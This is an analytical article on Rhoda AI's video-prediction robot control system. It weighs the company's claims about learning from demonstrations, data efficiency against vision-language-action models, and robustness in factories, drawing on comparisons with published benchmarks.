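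With three cups, a guess is right one time in three, so one successful game is weak evidence of memory. Four in a row would happen by luck only about once in 81 attempts. Rhoda doesn't report how many games the robot played or won, and it gives no short-context model's result for comparison. Diffusion Forcing does report a success rate for a robot arm that swapped fruit, a task that needed a similar kind of memory.

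### Putting a lesson in the context

A long context can also hold examples that show a model how to do a task. This use is familiar from language models, where a user writes an example question with its answer, adds a new question, and the model answers in the same manner. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to Generalist AI, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 reached an average accuracy of about 45% across a broad set of tasks with one example in the prompt, and up to about 65% with around 100 examples.

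Rhoda's version uses video. A person does the task in front of a camera, and the computer places the recording $d$ in the context ahead of the robot's own frames. The video model then predicts

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid d,\, x_{\le t})$$

Unlike post-training, learning from one example does not change the weights $\theta$, the numbers that the network learned in training. The network stores keys and values for the person's video frames just as it does for the robot's, so when the robot reaches the point where the person picked up a cup, the attention layers can use what happened next in the demonstration. The model still has to replace the hand with a gripper and allow for objects that are in different places.

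Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* that words leave most tasks underspecified, which would be a reason to instruct a robot with a video instead of a sentence. "Put away the groceries", for example, leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face. Paxton thinks the ideal specification would be one demonstration on the same hardware. A video of a person is somewhat less ideal because the robot has to work out its own grip and arm movements, but almost anyone can record one.

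A demonstration takes up memory that the robot would otherwise use to keep track of its own work. Generalist AI used demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds in a 30-second window, which left 18 to 27 seconds for the robot's work. A ten-minute demonstration would fit into 300 frames only at one frame every two seconds, and would leave no frames for the robot's work.

### Sorting and drawing

For the sorting test, Rhoda trained the model with about a dozen objects on one table, then tested the robot with new objects in an office. Changing the objects and setting checks whether the model had only memorised where the training objects belong, which would not let it sort new ones.

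The robot already learned to pick things up in training, so the person's video mostly has to show it which object goes where. With four objects and two bins, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible ways to sort, so the robot needs to extract only four yes-or-no choices from the video. This is useful in a warehouse, where the sorting rule may change more often than the movements do, but it is much easier than learning to tie a knot from one video.

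A robot might also sort correctly without using the lesson, if the right answer is to put similar things together. Generalist AI found that models it had trained only to place one block in a bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category unprompted. A good control would keep the objects and the table the same but have the person in the video sort the opposite way. If the robot reversed its choices too, it must be using the video.

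The drawing test is stronger evidence because the robot has to follow the order of the strokes in the video, which the finished picture doesn't reveal. A figure made of five strokes can be drawn in $5! = 120$ orders, or in 3,840 ways if each stroke may also start from either end. A robot would be very unlikely to match the person's order on such a figure by chance, unless the person followed a common habit such as working from top to bottom.

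The drawing test requires less memory of the robot's own actions than the returns job, because every finished stroke stays on the paper. It also avoids most of the difficulties of handling objects, since nothing slips or tears and a line can be off by a few millimetres and still be recognisable.

Rhoda does not report the number of attempts or the success rate for either test, or compare the results with those of a robot that received no video or only a written instruction. Wooten told Koetsier that the tests were "a couple of human-following demos" and that Rhoda was still doing a lot of research on the method.

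### What rivals measured

Two competitors published figures for similar abilities in August 2026. Generalist AI tested its model GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, including opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. The model succeeded 59% of the time with one demonstration in its context and no further training, and 83% of the time after ten small updates to its weights, using five minutes of recordings per task. The company says that it never trained the model to learn from context, and that skills learned this way are more brittle than those from further training.

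Most of Generalist's demonstrations contained more information than Rhoda's. They were recorded by people using handheld grippers or came from the robot, so they included movements and sensor readings as well as video. The robot could copy a bare-handed person only "in some cases". When Generalist put separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money from it into the context, the robot did both in turn, adding connecting movements that neither recording contained.

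Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a system closer to Rhoda's in this respect, because it is prompted with a single video of a person. The robot potted a plant, cooked a pancake, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. Skild had not trained it on any of these tasks, some of which took up to ten minutes. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after Skild started recording the demonstration.

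Skild also ran the comparison that Rhoda's demonstrations lack. It trained two policies on the same data, one to follow videos and one to follow written instructions. With 100,000 hours of training data, the policy that followed videos completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, against 9% for the one that followed text. When a step failed, a person put things right so that the robot could attempt the next one. The 66% therefore isn't the share of tasks that the robot would finish alone. If every step had that chance and any failure ended the attempt, a ten-step task would succeed only

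$$0.66^{10} \approx 1.6\%$$

of the time. The real rate could be much higher, because some tasks are easier than others and the robot often retried after a mistake.

Skild's results also suggest how to interpret Rhoda's move to an office. Skild measured how much the test conditions differed from training separately from how much the lesson differed from the robot's own scene. Its robot coped when the objects in the lesson were different or in other positions, but did considerably worse when the new layout required the opposite arm for half of the actions. If the same arm can still reach the objects, a new room may therefore be an easier test than a small rearrangement of the table that forces the robot to switch arms.

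### Wooten's forecast

Wooten gave Koetsier a practical reason to reduce the ten hours of recordings needed to teach a robot a task. Ten hours is a small amount for a job that stays the same for years, but a worker who packs kits may receive a new type of item every couple of hours. By the time the robot had learned to handle one, several others would have come and gone. Rhoda therefore wants robots that can do a new task straight away from a written or visual instruction. Wooten said predictions were hard, but that this felt "on the order of one to two years away", which means 2027 or 2028.

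He called this zero-shot learning, meaning learning with no examples of the task. Generalist would call the visual version one-shot, because the person's video is an example. The evidence for the forecast is much better for videos than for text.

Wooten also didn't say how reliable the robot would have to be. If it only has to succeed more often than not on short tasks, Generalist had arguably achieved that with video-like demonstrations by August 2026. A factory would need far greater reliability. Skild needed roughly 380 recorded demonstrations of a new task for its text-following policy to match the performance achieved with one video lesson. At two minutes each, those demonstrations would take almost 13 hours, about as much as Rhoda recorded for each of its customer jobs. One video might therefore save a lot of recording, but even 2,000 demonstrations took Skild's policy only to 86%.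 Rhoda doesn't appear to have published any one-shot results since March.

Learning from text alone looks further off, judging by Skild's 9%, but that figure comes from a VLA, and a video model may do better. The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* describes a Harvard video model that consistently beat leading VLAs on tasks outside its training data. In one task, it followed a prompt to put a bottle on a piece of paper on a cluttered desk. Skild says that words are usually enough for simple actions like this. Koetsier's example of telling a new robot to lift things off a conveyor and put them "over there" consists of such actions, so a sentence might be enough to start the robot working well before a sentence could teach it to cook a pancake.

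## Whether video training needs less robot data than rival methods

Whether ten hours of recordings is a small amount depends on how much other methods need. Wooten told Koetsier that some VLAs have needed "on the order of 10,000 hours of data" to learn a fairly simple task, and Koetsier asks in his headline whether Rhoda needs 1,000 times less. Wooten didn't name the VLAs. The best-known figure of that size is the roughly 10,000 hours of robot data used for general pretraining of Physical Intelligence's π0. That figure doesn't measure how much data a single task requires.

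### Three uses of robot data

Developers use robot data for up to three purposes: general pretraining, teaching one task and, in a design like Rhoda's, training the inverse dynamics model. Rhoda gives the same figure, about ten hours, for teaching a new task and for training inverse dynamics on a new type of robot, so the two are easy to confuse.

The table separates these amounts for Rhoda, two other video-based policies and one VLA.

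| System | Robot data before the task | Data for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Rhoda's DVA | none reported in pretraining; about 10 hours per type of robot for inverse dynamics | 11 and 17 hours |
| mimic-video, on a pair of robot hands | 200 hours of video | about 1.5 and 2.2 hours |
| LingBot-VA | about 16,000 hours | 50 demonstrations |
| π0.5, as tested against LingBot-VA | pretrained (its predecessor π0 used about 10,000 hours) | the same 50 demonstrations |

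Rhoda needs less robot data than these systems for pretraining, but not for learning each task. LingBot-VA's 50 demonstrations would total less than two hours if each took two minutes. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 reached an 83% success rate on short tasks with five minutes of recordings per task. Rhoda's tasks are longer, though, and a robot that has to work for 90 minutes without help needs to be much more reliable than that. Hours of data per task are therefore a poor basis for comparison unless the tasks and success rates are the same.

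Comparing hours of data can also be misleading because tasks differ in length. In the real-robot test of *mimic-video*, 93 minutes of package-sorting data contained 512 episodes, or about 11 seconds each. Rhoda's 11 hours of bearing data would contain 330 examples if each lasted two minutes, so the sorting robot may have had more examples in about a seventh as many hours of data.

The size of the saving depends on how many tasks a developer wants to teach. For $N$ tasks on one type of robot, the total is

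$$H(N) = P + I + N D$$

where $P$ is the robot data for pretraining, $I$ the data for inverse dynamics and $D$ the data per task. Take $P = 0$, $I = 10$ and $D = 11$ hours for Rhoda. For a VLA, take $P = 10{,}000$ and $I = 0$, and assume that it also needs 11 hours per task.

| Tasks | Rhoda | VLA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 hours | 10,011 hours | 477 |
| 100 | 1,110 hours | 11,100 hours | 10 |
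| 1,000 | 11,010 hours | 21,000 hours | 1.9 |

A ratio near 1,000 therefore requires counting all of a VLA's pretraining data toward a single task. Physical Intelligence has released π0.5 publicly, and a company that downloads a pretrained VLA doesn't have to collect that data. Still, avoiding 10,000 hours of teleoperation would be a real advantage for a new developer. A useful test would be whether web video can replace general robot pretraining without making each task harder to teach.

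Most developers of video-based policies haven't relied on web video alone. Besides LingBot-VA, with its 16,000 hours, one example is Being-H0.7, a hybrid of the video and VLA approaches. Its developers used 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations and 200,000 hours of first-person human video, according to *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, NVIDIA's guide to video-based policies. The guide treats video's data advantage as a hypothesis that lacks "clean matched comparisons", although NVIDIA develops such models itself.

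### The same action decoder on two backbones

*mimic-video* comes closest to a matched comparison. It tested two policies that used the same kind of action decoder on different pretrained networks. The first used Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with two billion parameters. The second used PaliGemma, an image-and-text model with three billion parameters, which made it a VLA in the style of π0.5. Both policies learned from the same robot datasets, without pretraining on other robots' data.

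The researchers tested the video-based decoder and the VLA on 30 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The video-based decoder matched the VLA's best success rate with five demonstrations per task, or 10% of the data. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 77% of the time. With all the data, it reached 93.9%, compared with 85.9% for the VLA. It also learned about twice as fast.

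This is good evidence that video is a better starting point than images and text when robot data is scarce, but the saving is tenfold, not a thousandfold. The saving also applies only to the action decoder, since both backbones had already been trained on robot data. The VLA also lacked the robot pretraining that the real π0.5 has. A policy with such pretraining scored 96.9% on the same tasks, ahead of mimic-video. In another simulated test, mimic-video averaged 46.9% and the VLA 35.4%, though the VLA was better at stacking blocks.

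The researchers then tested mimic-video on two robot arms with human-like hands. It succeeded 93% of the time at handing over packages and 72% at packing. A smaller policy trained for each task succeeded 74% and 43% of the time, even with extra cameras on the wrists. The researchers didn't test a VLA on this robot, so the result doesn't show how much data one would have needed.

In another test, the researchers gave the decoder the real future video instead of the predicted one. Success rose to nearly 100%, even with a video model that had never trained on the robot's recordings. Most failures therefore came from mistakes in the predicted video, not from translating video into movement. This supports Rhoda's claim that inverse dynamics needs little data. It also suggests that the 11 or 17 hours of task recordings mainly teach the model what should happen next, which it can't fully learn from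 web video of other activities.

### LingBot-VA against π0.5

Li and colleagues compared LingBot-VA with π0.5, including its robot pretraining. They trained both on the same 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, then ran 20 trials per task on a physical robot, alternating between the two policies. LingBot-VA completed 59.2% of its trials, and π0.5 completed 39.2%. With credit for partial progress, LingBot-VA scored 79.2% and π0.5 scored 65.4%.

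They also varied the number of demonstrations for making breakfast on the real robot and for RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The table gives the progress scores.

| Demonstrations | Breakfast, LingBot-VA | Breakfast, π0.5 | Simulation, LingBot-VA | Simulation, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 46.6% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 45.5% | 58.2% | 50.7% |
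| 25 | 81.7% | 60.0% | 74.2% | 70.5% |
| 50 | 97.0% | 73.0% | 84.6% | 81.2% |

On the breakfast task, LingBot-VA did about as well with 10 demonstrations as π0.5 did with 25. Linear interpolation between the measured points suggests that LingBot-VA would have needed about 19 demonstrations to match the score π0.5 reached with 50, a ratio of roughly 2.7. In simulation, it would have needed about 42, a ratio of only 1.2. LingBot-VA consistently needed less task data, but its advantage is hundreds of times smaller than the ratio in Koetsier's headline.

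The breakfast results contain a scoring error that understates LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5. By the paper's rule, a trial succeeds only if the robot completes all ten steps. LingBot-VA's 15 successes follow this rule, but Li and colleagues credit π0.5 with 14 successes even though it missed at least one step in every trial. Those 14 are the trials in which π0.5 completed the last two steps, regardless of earlier misses. Under the ten-step rule, LingBot-VA has 15 successes and π0.5 has none. If completing the last two steps is enough, LingBot-VA has 19 and π0.5 has 14.

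The task closest to Rhoda's work was opening a parcel. The robot had to pick up a utility knife, push out the blade, pass the knife to the other hand, cut the seal and lift the lid. According to the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, LingBot-VA succeeded in 13 trials and π0.5 in five. Both nearly always handled the knife correctly, but π0.5 failed more often at cutting the seal. If the policies were equally good, a gap this wide would occur about once in 40 such tests.

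π0.5 did better at folding clothes. It completed six trials to LingBot-VA's seven but scored 62.9% for progress, against 48.8%. LingBot-VA got no further than the first fold in nine of its 20 trials, and π0.5 in four. Video prediction should be especially helpful with soft objects, because it gives the robot a picture of how the cloth will move, so this is a notable exception.

LingBot-VA was also pretrained on 16,000 hours of robot data, so its results don't show that web video can replace robot pretraining. When Li and colleagues skipped that pretraining and started from the video generator Wan 2.2, success on the standard version of RoboTwin fell from 92.0% to 80.6% overall, and from 90.4% to 67.6% on tasks with three steps. Without robot pretraining, the video-based policy's overall success rate was roughly the same as that of π0.5, a VLA that averaged 82.7% on the same benchmark.

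Rhoda could answer that Wan, unlike its own model, wasn't built for robots. Some evidence suggests that a video-based policy can do without the robot pretraining. NVIDIA reports that Fast-WAM, which also starts from Wan and has a similar design to LingBot-VA, comes close to LingBot-VA on simulated benchmarks without the 16,000 hours. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both depend on simulations in which the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks.

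Other design choices can matter as much as the choice between video models and VLAs. Two policies that both use pretrained video models scored similarly on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with very different amounts of task data. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) reports 67.1% success with 50 demonstrations per task, while the earlier Video Policy scored 66.0% with 300.

### Memory as a separate advantage

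Video-based policies often receive more history than VLAs, so a difference in their results may come from the history rather than from video training. Li and colleagues measured the effect of history with two tasks. In one, the robot had to wipe a plate exactly six times. In the other, it had to find a block in one of two boxes. It opened the right-hand box first, but in the tests the block was always in the left-hand one. A robot that doesn't remember opening the right-hand box has a 50% chance of opening it again.

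LingBot-VA succeeded every time at both tasks, while π0.5 had success rates of 47% and 50%, so π0.5 did about as well at the box search as a policy without memory would. The tests are strong evidence for keeping a long history, but a VLA with enough memory might pass them too. Some of LingBot-VA's lead on long tasks such as making breakfast could also come from memory, and that part of the lead would be weaker evidence of how efficiently video models learn.

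### Where VLAs match or beat video models

On the full LIBERO benchmark, the difference has almost disappeared. Li and colleagues report success rates of 98.5% for LingBot-VA, 98.1% for X-VLA and 96.9% for π0.5. With so few failures left, the benchmark can no longer show which approach is better.

Tasks that a policy was not trained on are harder. *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained several policies on 43 RoboTwin tasks and tested them on the other seven, with 200 trials per task.

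| Policy | Type | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 | video | 31.6% |
| DreamZero | video | 27.2% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 16.9% |
| LingBot-VLA | VLA | 11.9% |
| LingBot-VA | video | 10.4% |
| Fast-WAM | video | 8.4% |
| StarVLA-OFT | VLA | 4.4% |

LingBot-VA beats π0.5 when it has demonstrations of the task, but does worse than π0.5 here, without them. Its video training evidently helped it more with learning new tasks from examples than with doing them unaided. The two best policies are both video models, so the result doesn't show that VLAs are better in general. DreamZero's larger size (14 billion parameters, compared with LingBot-VA's 5.3 billion) may account for part of the gap between them.

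Evidence from physical robots favours DreamZero. In April 2026 it scored 1750 on RoboArena, a benchmark in which different laboratories test general-purpose policies on real robots, while π0.5 scored 1622. NVIDIA says DreamZero's robot data came only from DROID, with no further pretraining on other robots. DROID's more than 50,000 demonstrations amount to far more than ten hours of data, but the result suggests that a video model can make up for a smaller range of robot data. On three unfamiliar multi-step tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that DreamZero succeeded 20% of the time and π0.5 6.7%. All of DreamZero's successes came from stacking bowls, and each policy had only ten attempts per task.

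The same researchers showed that a video model can also generate some of its own training data. They gave Cosmos3 a starting image and an instruction, and it generated a video of the whole task together with the matching actions. A vision-language model discarded videos in which the robot didn't finish the task. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the actions from each remaining video and discarded examples where these differed too much from the generated actions. After four rounds of training on the remaining examples, success on the seven unseen tasks rose from 26.9% to 68.0%, without new demonstrations or robot movement. Success on the three real-robot tasks rose from 20% to 76.7%.

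A standard VLA can't do this alone, since it doesn't predict what the cameras will see next. The method might save far more task data than anything in the comparisons above. However, the main simulated tests used the same scenes as the generated examples, so the 68.0% doesn't show how well the policy would perform in a new layout. The gains also varied. DreamZero improved from 28.5% to 46.4% but made almost no progress at stacking three blocks. Rhoda hasn't reported using such a method, though it already has a video model and an inverse dynamics model.

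### What the other designs do differently

None of these systems works exactly as Rhoda's does, so their results are only indirect evidence about the DVA. Rhoda's system generates finished video and passes it to a separate inverse dynamics model. LingBot-VA also predicts video before actions, so NVIDIA puts it in the same family. But LingBot-VA's two networks share information at every layer, and its past actions feed back into the video prediction.

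*Cosmos Policy*, like DreamZero, uses a single network for video and actions, but it encodes the actions as extra video frames so the pretrained network can handle them without a new kind of output. Video Policy and mimic-video feed the video network's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a picture, to an action decoder. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but skips video generation when it controls the robot.

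Skipping some or all of the video generation saves time. On one graphics processor, LingBot-VA takes about half a second to produce 16 actions, even though it uses only five denoising steps for the video. In simulation, Li and colleagues cut the steps from 25 to 15, and the success rate hardly changed (92.93% and 92.91%). They had trained the action network on partly noisy video, so it could work without a sharp picture.

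*mimic-video* got its best average result on one set of simulated tasks by running the video network once on pure noise, before any picture had formed. The researchers think that finished predictions contain small flaws that were absent from the action decoder's training data, and that stopping early avoids them. Even with real future video, the decoder's errors were lowest when the video was about 40% noise. Choosing the best noise level for each task raised average success from 46.9% to 56.3%.

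Despite these results, generating finished video has at least two advantages for Rhoda. The generated frames look like camera frames, so its inverse dynamics model can learn from ordinary recordings, including those of random movement. Engineers can also watch a prediction to see whether the robot failed because the plan was bad or because the plan was badly translated into movement. However, generating finished video takes more computation and may sacrifice some accuracy.

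Researchers disagree about whether the robot needs to predict video while it works. When Li and colleagues kept video as a training aid but removed the prediction step, the success rate fell from 92.93% to 48.31%. Fast-WAM also uses video only in training, yet it performs about as well as the full LingBot-VA in simulation. The guide from NVIDIA treats simulated results alone as unconvincing. Perhaps a model built around video prediction fails when that step is removed, while one designed without it can learn to compensate.

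Overlapping prediction with movement, as Rhoda does, also trades some reliability for speed. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues found that it let the robot finish tasks twice as fast and reduced success only from 92.9% to 90.4%. Without their correction for outdated predictions, success fell to 74.3%, and to 32.9% on three-step tasks. They also tried a bidirectional version of the model, which succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the causal one. This result is some of the best outside support for Rhoda's choice of a causal model.

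### Rhoda's claims to be first

Rhoda says it was the first to pretrain a causal video model from scratch for robot control, and the first to denoise full video during real-time control. Whether these claims are true depends on how narrowly one reads them.

Other developers had trained video models from scratch for robots before Rhoda, and NVIDIA describes two examples from 2023. One of them, UniPi, by Yilun Du and colleagues, generated a video plan and used inverse dynamics to recover the actions, which is essentially Rhoda's method. Its developers had to pretrain the video generator themselves because no suitable open one existed. But UniPi wasn't a causal model, and it didn't update its video plan with new observations as the robot moved.

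GR-1 is a more serious challenge to the first claim. It is a transformer in the style of GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from earlier ones, and it was trained to predict future frames of internet video and then trained on robot data. That would ordinarily count as a causal video model pretrained from scratch for robot control. But GR-1's policy network had only about 21 million parameters, and GR-1 used video prediction to improve its choice of actions instead of turning a generated video into movement. Rhoda may well have been the first to pretrain a large causal video generator for this purpose, since LingBot-VA and DreamZero both started from versions of Wan.

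The claim about full denoising is more plausible. LingBot-VA stops denoising partway, mimic-video uses internal features, and UniPi didn't run in a closed loop. DreamZero comes closest, but its fastest form uses a single denoising step, which Rhoda might not count as full denoising. Being first would be a considerable engineering achievement, but it wouldn't show that full denoising is the best way to control a robot. The results from mimic-video and LingBot-VA suggest that it often isn't necessary.

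### A test that would settle the data claim

The existing comparisons change several things at once. LingBot-VA and π0.5 differ in their pretraining data and in how much history they receive, as well as in whether they predict video. A better experiment would start with four models of the same size and with the same length of history:

| | No general robot pretraining | 10,000 hours of robot pretraining |
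|---|---|---|
| **Web video** | A | B |
| **Web images and text** | C | D |

Model A would be Rhoda's, and model D a conventional VLA. The researchers would train each of them on 1, 3, 10 and 30 hours of recordings of the same job, such as unpacking bearings, and count any separate inverse dynamics data towards model A's and model B's totals. For a chosen success rate $s$, the saving in task data would be

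$$R(s) = \frac{h_D(s)}{h_A(s)}$$

where $h$ is the number of hours each model needs to reach it. Comparing A with C would show what web video adds when there is no robot pretraining, and comparing A with B would show what Rhoda gives up by doing without it.

Twenty trials per model wouldn't be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the researchers would need about

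$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1)}{(0.9-0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

trials for each. Four models with four amounts of data make 16 policies, so at 200 trials each and two minutes per trial the robot would run for about 107 hours. Someone would have to reset the boxes, and training the four models would cost far more than the trials. The researchers should also publish the scoring rule in advance and have people score the trials without knowing which model was in control.

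If model A matched model D after ten hours of task data, web video would have replaced 10,000 hours of robot pretraining, and the most important part of Rhoda's claim would be right. If model D needed only one hour to reach the same success rate, Rhoda would still avoid the pretraining but would need nine more hours of task data for every new job.

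## Whether the system can cope with unpredictable factories

A robot that learns a job from ten hours of recordings is only useful if it keeps working when the factory no longer looks like the recordings. In its launch press release, Rhoda AI says it set out to help robots cope with "shifting layouts, previously unseen objects, and unpredictable workflows". It adds that its technology has already worked autonomously in production environments, where robots must handle "continuously changing materials, layouts, and workflows". Sriram reports a stronger claim from Rhoda for Reuters, that the system can handle the unpredictability of industrial environments.

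The press release describes what production environments generally require of robots, but it doesn't specify which changes Rhoda's robots encountered or how often they coped with them.

Singh gave a more specific example to Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by SiliconANGLE. He said Rhoda's model can handle a turned phone because it has seen "so many other examples of objects that are at different orientations". This is plausible, because web video shows phones at many angles. But it shows hands picking them up, and a gripper may need a different approach to a phone lying flat. Rhoda could test the claim by recording every example with the phone upright and then testing the robot with the phone turned, but it hasn't published such a test.

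In the press release, Jens Wiese of Leitmotif praises Rhoda's "ability to adapt to conditions that typically require human intervention", but as an investor he isn't an independent judge.

### What can change in a factory

A turned box and a worn-out gripper are both unpredictable, but a robot that copes with one may not cope with the other.

| Change | What Rhoda has shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
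| Known object in a new position | Long runs in which cardboard and packaging rarely lie the same way twice | Success rates for measured shifts and rotations |
| New object | Sorting new objects in an office after one human demonstration | A success rate, or a new object in a customer's job |
| Damaged packaging | Containers with irregular debris in them | How often torn or crushed packaging appeared, and what happened |
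| Changed order of work | Drawing strokes in the order a person drew them | A change of order in a factory job |
| Person entering the workspace | No published test | Whether the robot slows, stops or carries on |
| Machine fault | No published test | Behaviour with a dirty camera, worn gripper or slipping joint |

Rhoda has the most evidence for the first kind of change, but results from other video-based policies suggest that success even there isn't assured. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares several policies on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways. The three policies below each succeeded at least 96.9% of the time on the unaltered tasks.

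| What the testers altered | LingBot-VA (video) | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 53.1% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Camera | 40.9% | 75.4% | 23.4% |
| Objects | 76.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 82.3% | 96.9% | 88.2% |
| Sensor noise | 64.4% | 89.7% | 62.7% |
| Robot's starting state | 83.0% | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| Instruction | 86.4% | 85.6% | 75.7% |
| Overall | 69.5% | 85.7% | 71.4% |

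A new background almost halved LingBot-VA's success rate and hardly affected the two VLAs. This is surprising because web video shows a vast range of backgrounds, and LingBot-VA learned from it. Perhaps the model lost some of that breadth when its developers trained it on a narrow set of robot scenes. The same could happen to Rhoda's model when it is trained on 11 hours of recordings from one workstation. The camera result should matter less to Rhoda for now, because its arms stand on fixed platforms and the cameras can stay put, but it would matter more on a robot that drives between workstations.

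Broader comparisons of video-based policies and VLAs disagree. *OpenWAM* (2026) finds that video-based policies fit familiar conditions better and VLAs generalise better to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of Rhoda's pitch. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) cites a recent study that found video-based policies generally more robust to changes in noise, lighting and layout, though still vulnerable to geometric shifts. In simulation, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that video-based policies often make more progress with the right object and disturb other objects less. These studies mostly compare systems that differ in training data as well as design. *OpenWAM* concludes that large and diverse pretraining data can make up for the weakness of either design, so Rhoda's hundreds of millions of videos might help it more than its choice to predict video.

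Rhoda's co-founder makes more modest claims about changing workflows than the company does in its press release. Wooten told Koetsier that a good early job has "some variability, but bounded" in the number of ways it can branch. That is a sensible way to choose a first job, but it means Rhoda's trials involve more predictable factory work. A robot that succeeds in them may not manage a station where the work changes every few hours.

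A person entering the workspace poses a different problem, because the robot has to get out of the way before doing anything else. By Wooten's timings, a new event can take 0.7 seconds to affect the arm. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about a metre in that time. Wooten also thinks that predicting a human operator's actions 30 seconds ahead "probably isn't useful". A manufacturer would therefore want separate sensors that stop the arm directly, whatever the video model predicts.

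Machine faults could undermine both the video model and the inverse dynamics model in Rhoda's system. If the gripper's pads wear smooth, a box will slip from a grip that used to hold it. The video model learned from recordings in which the gripper lifted the box, so it may keep predicting a successful lift. If a joint slips, the inverse dynamics model will give commands that suit an arm in good condition. New camera images would let the system correct a small, steady error, but they can't restore the worn pads' grip.

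### When the predicted video is wrong

*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Princeton and Temple universities, lists the typical faults of video models. Objects appear, vanish or deform in ways that violate physics, and videos, especially long ones, depart from the user's instructions.

*VeriTouch* gives recent figures for both faults, from a test of five video generators on 25 scenes of robot tasks, with three videos per scene. GPT-6.1 Terra judged that the generators followed the instruction in 20% to 87% of cases. Their physics scores, which average two other AI judges' ratings rather than count the videos that obeyed the laws of physics, were all between 48% and 54%. *VeriTouch*'s own generator, after training on robot recordings, scored 100% for instructions but only 53% for physics. Post-training may therefore help a model show the right task without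 making the physics much more believable. The scores are rough, though, and a second judge put the best of the five at 81% for instructions and the worst at 51%.

Rhoda's main defence is that its system keeps taking in new camera images. The model predicts only half a second ahead from real images, while these tests rate videos of entire tasks, in which errors have much longer to grow. If an object vanishes from one prediction, the next camera frame will still show it.

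Looking again works well against random errors, but not when the model misreads the scene and the next image doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose clear plastic film covers the bearings and the model doesn't recognise it. The model predicts the gripper reaching in and closing on a bearing, but the gripper presses on the film instead. The new image looks almost the same as the last, so the model makes the same prediction again. Hundreds of frames of context would at least record the failed attempts, but to use that record, the model would need to have learned from examples of someone giving up on one approach and trying another.

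### When the robot can't follow the video

A predicted video can look right and still show movements that the robot can't carry out. *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced EVA, measured this problem in a system built like Rhoda's.

A small glitch in a video can demand a violent movement. If an arm's joint appears to turn by 5° between two frames at 30 frames a second, the implied speed is

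$$v = \frac{5^\circ}{1/30 \text{ s}} = 150^\circ/\text{s}$$

which many arms can manage. But if the joint was still in the frame before, it has to reach that speed within a thirtieth of a second:

$$\alpha = \frac{150^\circ/\text{s}}{1/30 \text{ s}} = 4{,}500^\circ/\text{s}^2$$

This is several times what a typical arm can deliver. A viewer would see at most a slight twitch.

Wang and colleagues had people rate 210 generated videos without knowing which model had made them. The raters judged 68.1% of the videos from the model before EVA to be perfect, meaning that the arm and objects moved plausibly, the robot followed the instruction and the task appeared complete. A simulated robot carrying out that model's plans on the same 21 tasks succeeded only 45.8% of the time. These figures suggest that a good-looking plan often fails, although they aren't directly comparable because the trials weren't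 replays of the rated videos.

Training with EVA's penalties for jerky or excessive movement raised the share of perfect videos by nearly 16 percentage points, to 83.8%, and the robot's success rate by about 6.5 points, to 52.3%. An engineer who judged the model by its videos would have overestimated the progress.

EVA's training improved success more than smoothing the commands after extracting them, a simpler fix that Rhoda might use. On three tasks, the success rate was 51.7% with smoothing and 53.0% without it. Generating four videos and choosing the one with the best commands raised the rate to 63.3%, but took four times as much video generation, which would be difficult for a robot that needs a new plan every third of a second. EVA reached 65.0% with one video.

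Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can largely avoid the penalties without doing its task. One that barely moves gets almost no penalty, and neither does one that moves smoothly to the wrong object. EVA can therefore make a plan executable without making it correct. Rhoda hasn't said whether it trains its video model in a similar way.

The study also has some encouraging results for Rhoda. On a physical two-armed robot, with 250 demonstrations of five tasks, the video-based system had a higher overall success rate than the VLA π0. Its lead was clearest on five tasks outside the training set.

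### Forces that cameras don't show

A gripper resting on an egg looks much like one about to crush it. *VeriTouch* addresses this problem with touch sensors on the gripper in five real tasks: picking up a crisp, picking up an egg, pressing a charger, handling a pull-back toy car and wiping a whiteboard.

A policy with touch sensors, trained only on real demonstrations, scored 94.0% for approaching the object, 54.7% for making contact properly and 33.0% for completing the task. Most of the failures came after the robot had reached the object, which is discouraging for a method whose main strength is predicting how things look when they move.

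It isn't clear how much touch sensors alone would help. Trained only on real demonstrations, two touch-sensing policies succeeded 20.0% and 31.3% of the time, while π0.5, which had only cameras, succeeded 19.7% of the time. *VeriTouch* improved all three by generating extra demonstrations that included touch readings. When the developers replaced the generated readings with ones that indicated no contact, the better touch policy's success rate fell from 51.7% to 26.0%. That drop may overstate the value of touch, because the altered data also taught the policy that it could hold an object while its sensors registered no contact. The policy did worse with this data than with no generated data at all.

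The developers' filtering of the generated demonstrations allows a cleaner comparison. The success rate was 43.3% when they checked only the video and 51.7% when they also checked the touch readings. For wiping the whiteboard, the extra check nearly doubled the rate, from 23.3% to 45.0%. Apparently, some demonstrations had looked fine but involved the wrong contact.

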